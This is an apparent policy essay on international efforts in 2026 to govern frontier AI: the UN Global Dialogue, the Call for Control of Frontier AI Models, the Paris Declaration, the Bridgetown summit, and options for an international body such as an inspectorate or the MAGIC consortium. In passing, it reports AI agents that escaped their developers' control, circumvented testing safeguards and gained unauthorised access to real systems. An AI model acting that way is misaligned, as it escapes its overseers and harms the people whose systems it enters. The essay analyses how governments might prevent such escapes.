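The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Every UN member could attend, whereas the hosts of the earlier summits chose whom to invite. A UN advisory body had found in 2024 that 118 states belonged to none of seven major international AI initiatives. António Guterres said in November that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He presumably meant discussions outside the General Assembly, which had been adopting resolutions on AI since 2024.

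The Dialogue produces a summary by its two co-chairs, which governments do not negotiate. The UN Panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July, so governments also had only five days to read it before the Geneva meeting. The meeting could therefore widen the discussion but was unlikely to settle much.

The Security Council has much stronger powers. If it decides that something threatens international peace, it can impose obligations on every UN member. In 2004 it used this power to require all states to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. It could in principle require all states to make AI developers report escaped agents. But a resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. The Council discussed frontier AI on 23 September, but the debate itself imposed no obligations, and the United States and China, both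 permanent members, took opposite positions on global governance.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Two days before the Council met, a group of leaders headed by Norway's prime minister and Finland's president published a one-page appeal. The text is on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It refers to AI systems that had circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The signatories want:

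- companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks
- governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trustworthy evaluations
- UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds

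Leaders or ministers from 20 countries signed at the launch: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by then.

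The proposed institution is the most ambitious idea in the 2026 texts, because verification would require someone other than the developer and its government to check what is happening. The signatories committed only to exploring it. They also addressed their demand for mandatory testing to companies, which is odd because only governments can make a test mandatory, and the signatories did not promise to do so at home. Australia did propose a safety regulator seven weeks later, though the breach of its health portal was probably the main reason.

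### The Paris Declaration

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, brought in the companies. On 9 November he gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers at the Élysée Palace and by video. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) are the same agreement under two names. The Dutch government classes it as a "diplomatic statement". It has three commitments:

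1. Governments, researchers and developers will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control and help with cyberattacks or weapons. They will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and create a shared public repository.
2. Everyone will take responsibility according to their role, and comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Developers will disclose known risks and build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.
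3. All parties will share information about serious incidents and develop early warning systems. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation.

The shutdown promise is probably the most valuable, because it covers the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped. Other promises are looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that admits few outsiders now could keep this promise without admitting more. The promise to comply with national standards has little effect in countries that have not set any. The signatories recognise the value of better incident reporting and will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but they do not agree to report incidents.

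Britain's signature does give MPs a commitment they can hold ministers to. Nine days after the meeting in Paris, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed weak protection for whistleblowers as one of the ten gaps it identified, and ministers have now told other governments that they will protect whistleblowers.

The published lists of signatories disagree:

| List | States | Companies |
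|---|---|---|
| Dutch government, 10 November | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |
| Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 10 November | The same, without Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom | The same, plus Sakana AI |
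| Macron, 23 November, as allAfrica reported | 18 heads of state and government, not named | 11 AI leaders, not named |

Late signatures may explain why the counts differ. On any count, the important non-signatories were the United States, China, Google and Meta. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, so his government knew what it was declining to sign. It is more encouraging that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed a text that their own government had not.

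CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text is too weak. It contains no shared limit on risk, so two developers could both comply while taking very different levels of risk. Macron responded in a video message to the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to agree to the principles before they can sell their products in a market. That would give the text force, but legislators in each market would first have to turn some loose wording into law.

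### Bridgetown, and what is binding

Barbados and the UN hosted the last of the year's meetings, on 23 November. There, Guterres asked states for a risk management framework within a year. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) adds that he wanted the framework to be globally inclusive and to help people keep control of the technology. He also said that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Taken literally, this principle would require a slowdown whenever safety research fell behind, although he told reporters that he did not want to stop innovation.

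The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which, according to Xinhua, urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the Global South's ability to use and test AI. Participants also wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade states to negotiate the framework. The UN's technology envoy has described the framework as neither a treaty nor regulation, so it would not be binding even if the negotiations fully succeeded.

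The promises in the Call for Control, the Paris Declaration and the Bridgetown texts are not legally binding and do not prohibit anything. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported that in September 2025 more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. That deadline is a few weeks away, and governments are not close to an agreement.

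The EU and several American states have binding laws on frontier models. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI binds countries that ratify it, once enough have done so. However, it is mainly about human rights and democracy, does not cover national defence, and lets each country decide how to deal with private companies. The Federal Trade Commission might also bring a deception case against a company that broke a voluntary promise.

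### A convention during Britain's G20 presidency

Britain chairs the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. The Business Committee has called for evidence on a global convention on AI safety that Britain could pursue as chair. The government has not adopted the idea. But according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, Burnham said in September that Britain would use the presidency to broker a global AI agreement, and he presented the country as an honest broker.

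The G20 is a reasonable place to start because the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus, its communiqués are not treaties, and most countries, including Barbados, do not belong to it. Britain would probably have to use the presidency to settle the main points and then open a text to every state.

A year is a short time to negotiate a treaty, but narrow treaties can take less. Governments agreed the convention on notification of nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl, while the Council of Europe's much broader AI convention took more than two years to negotiate. A convention that only required states to notify one another about escaped agents and other serious incidents might be achievable in 2027, but one that covered testing, liability and limits on development almost certainly would not be.

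Chernobyl also fits the gloomier argument of Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), which warned in March that rapid progress might become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too great to ignore. The break-ins of the following summer led to a burst of declarations but no treaty, which suggests that the break-ins did not frighten governments enough.

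Britain would have partners from the start. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that middle powers (influential countries other than the superpowers) increasingly see a need to cooperate. On 12 November Britain and Norway published the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers AI security and international governance, among other subjects. Norway will make frontier AI safety its priority when it leads Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

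But Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain also needs the United States and China if it wants guardrails that prevent loss of control. That seems right for that purpose, because companies in those two countries build nearly all the relevant models.

### What an international body could do

Some of the pressure for a permanent institution comes from the industry. Hsiao (2026), in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*, reported in July that more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies wanted a framework that could slow frontier development if risks outpaced human oversight. Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have proposed an international organisation that would make a coordinated slowdown possible. Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog* notes that Anthropic had said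 a week earlier that slowing down would probably be good, if it could be done. The proposal is partly self-interested, because a company loses much less from a rule that also stops its rivals than from stopping alone, but this is also why companies might keep such an agreement.

Proposals for an international institution differ mainly in how much states would have to give up. Three of the rows below come from the 2023 paper by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues. The Commission on Frontier AI proposed in that paper would only assess evidence.

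| Body | Existing model | What states give up | How anyone would check compliance | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards organisation (Ho and colleagues) | The UN's civil aviation agency | Some freedom to write their own rules | Audits of national regulators | Standards go out of date, or the leading states stay out |
| Collaborative that spreads access to AI (Ho and colleagues) | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | Money, and some control over who gets the technology | Conditions on users and audits | It spreads dangerous abilities, or offers models that nobody wants |
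| Joint safety research project (Ho and colleagues) | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Money, researchers and computing time | Little to check beyond contributions | Developers refuse access to their best models |
| Inspectorate | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Secrecy about chips and data centres | Inspections, chip counts and records of training | Hidden sites, stolen models, or more efficient training |
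| Single international developer (MAGIC) | None in operation | The right to develop advanced AI at home | A cap on computing power, with monitoring of data centres | One large country refuses, or the developer itself has an accident |

The standards organisation would be the easiest to join. In aviation, the UN agency sets standards and audits each country's regulator, and countries can refuse flights from those with poor oversight. An AI version could let members buy only from developers whose home regulators had passed an audit. This is close to Macron's idea about market access, and a small country would not have to test each model itself.

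CERN is a popular comparison, but people use it for two different projects. Twelve European states founded the laboratory in 1954 and shared the cost. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. That suits a joint project on AI safety, where wide publication is usually helpful. The main obstacles Ho and colleagues saw were that such a project might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they could do more good, and that the companies might not let it study their models.

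The other project is to build frontier models together. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) argues that countries other than the United States and China could do this in the next few years by pooling their computing power and investing significantly more. It says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in these countries, but some of them left for American companies long ago and might not want to come back. The countries would also start far behind in computing power. If the project succeeded, its members would depend less on American and Chinese suppliers, but the project would add another competitor to the race and could not safely publish everything it made.

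### Inspection, and the MAGIC proposal

The IAEA's inspectors can track nuclear material physically, by weighing it, sealing containers and installing cameras. They treat about 8 kg of plutonium as enough to make a bomb. If material goes missing, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council. The system did not detect Iraq's secret weapons programme, which inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. It also did not stop North Korea from expelling inspectors and announcing its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty within a few weeks in 2002 and 2003.

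Computing chips are the closest equivalent in AI to the plutonium that nuclear inspectors track. A few companies make the most advanced chips, and a large training run needs many thousands of them in buildings that use a noticeable amount of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips, but they would also need to check records of how the owner used them, because the same chip can answer customers' questions one day and train a model the next. A finished model is harder to track than chips, because a thief can copy its weights onto ordinary storage devices. An inspectorate could therefore help to prevent dangerous training, but would be of little use once a dangerous model had leaked.

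The most radical plan is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. Miotti now runs ControlAI, the group behind the British parliamentarians' statement on superintelligence. MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would fund it, share the benefits, and ban everyone else on their territory from doing the same. Narrower systems, such as models that read medical scans, would remain legal. In a related paper that year, Miotti and Akash Wasil added a global cap on the computing power that anyone else could use to train a model.

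A single developer is attractive because it has no rivals. If its researchers found something alarming, they could stop for a year without worrying that another company would overtake them.

The cap would have to fall over time. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every eight months. At that rate it halves three times in two years, so a cap just low enough to prevent a dangerous model in 2027 would have to be cut to an eighth of that level by 2029. After enough halvings, the cap would restrict ordinary businesses and universities, and inspectors would have to visit far more sites.

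Politics is a bigger obstacle. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control all dangerous atomic work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. China could make the same objection to MAGIC if American companies were ahead when it started. A monopoly would also give enormous power to whoever ran it, and a theft or an escape there would involve the most capable system in the world.

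### What the United States, China and other states want

The US government has consistently opposed centralized international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published that July, accuses international organisations of promoting burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and of yielding to Chinese influence. One of the plan's goals is for allies to buy American AI.

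Under the same plan, government experts would also test frontier models for national security risks. Washington therefore objects more to foreign control than to testing. It has accepted some cooperation, including the voluntary text it endorsed in New Delhi and a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. Britain could hope to extend agreements of this kind.

China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* from October 2023 is much friendlier to international institutions. It calls for AI to remain under human control and supports discussing a governing body within the UN. It also opposes "exclusive groups" and restrictions on other countries' access to technology, which is clearly aimed at American controls on chip exports. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai.

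China has more to offer here than the United States, but its documents commit it to less than they appear to. The 2023 initiative does not invite foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories. A Shanghai-based organisation focused on sharing technology would suit Chinese exporters, much as the American plan suits American ones. China is also absent from both the Call for Control and the Paris Declaration, so it is hard to tell what it would accept in practice.

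Countries without frontier developers care about safety, but most of their demands concern access and influence. African governments adopted a declaration in Kigali in April 2025 with plans for a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. Participants in Bridgetown asked for regional pools of specialised AI chips, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. Guterres supports a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. He also pointed to the UN Panel's new brief on the subject, which recommends that countries test models in their own languages, because models can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles.

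Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, also said, when asked by an interviewer, that a frontier developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. No international rule would require the developer to do so, and the Paris signatories only recognised that laws need to clarify responsibility when harm crosses borders.

Wider access and tighter control can conflict. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, warned the summit that safety was not always keeping up with AI, but he also wanted the technology to spread faster in the Global South, allAfrica reported. Microsoft has a commercial interest in faster adoption, but many of the governments present wanted it too. A treaty that only restricted AI would offer them little, and they could reasonably ask for something in return.

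### Is an agreement without the two leaders useless?

One objection to an agreement without the United States and China is that it would be useless. American and Chinese institutions produced nearly nine in ten of the notable AI models of 2025. If every signatory of the Call for Control banned superintelligence tomorrow, most of the companies trying to build it could carry on. An agent that escaped in California could reach a hospital in Oslo whether or not Norway had signed anything. This objection seems to me decisive against a ban or a cap on computing power.

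It is much weaker for rules about products. Developers want to sell in Europe, Japan and Canada, and if those markets all required the same independent test, passing it once would be cheaper than withdrawing. But a developer might release its best models there late, or the US government might retaliate. The White House has already blocked British officials from testing American models until October. A larger group of countries would be harder to block than Britain was, but nobody has tried it.

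Some willing states also control parts of the chip supply chain, including the Netherlands and Japan, which both signed the Paris Declaration. The Dutch company ASML has no rival for its most advanced chip-making machines, and Japanese companies supply essential chemicals and equipment. The two countries could threaten to withhold these supplies from a country that refused safety rules, though this would be an extreme step against an ally. The US government also has a say over where ASML's machines are exported, because they contain American parts.

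The members can also act without permission from Washington or Beijing. They can share incident reports, compare test results, protect whistleblowers and practise shutting down servers on their own territory. All of these measures would help if a foreign AI agent escaped human control.

The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is a fair test of what a partial agreement can do. More than 160 countries have joined since 1997, though the United States, China and Russia have not, and the legal trade in these mines has almost disappeared. But Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recently left because they feared Russia, which was not bound by the ban. An AI agreement that stopped its members from using something their rivals had would face the same pressure, and three of those five countries signed the Call for Control.

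The willing states would therefore do better to begin with duties that don't put members at a disadvantage to non-members, such as notifying others of incidents and giving testers access. Notification would also be the easiest duty to extend to the United States and China, since each would want to know quickly if the other had lost control of an AI agent.
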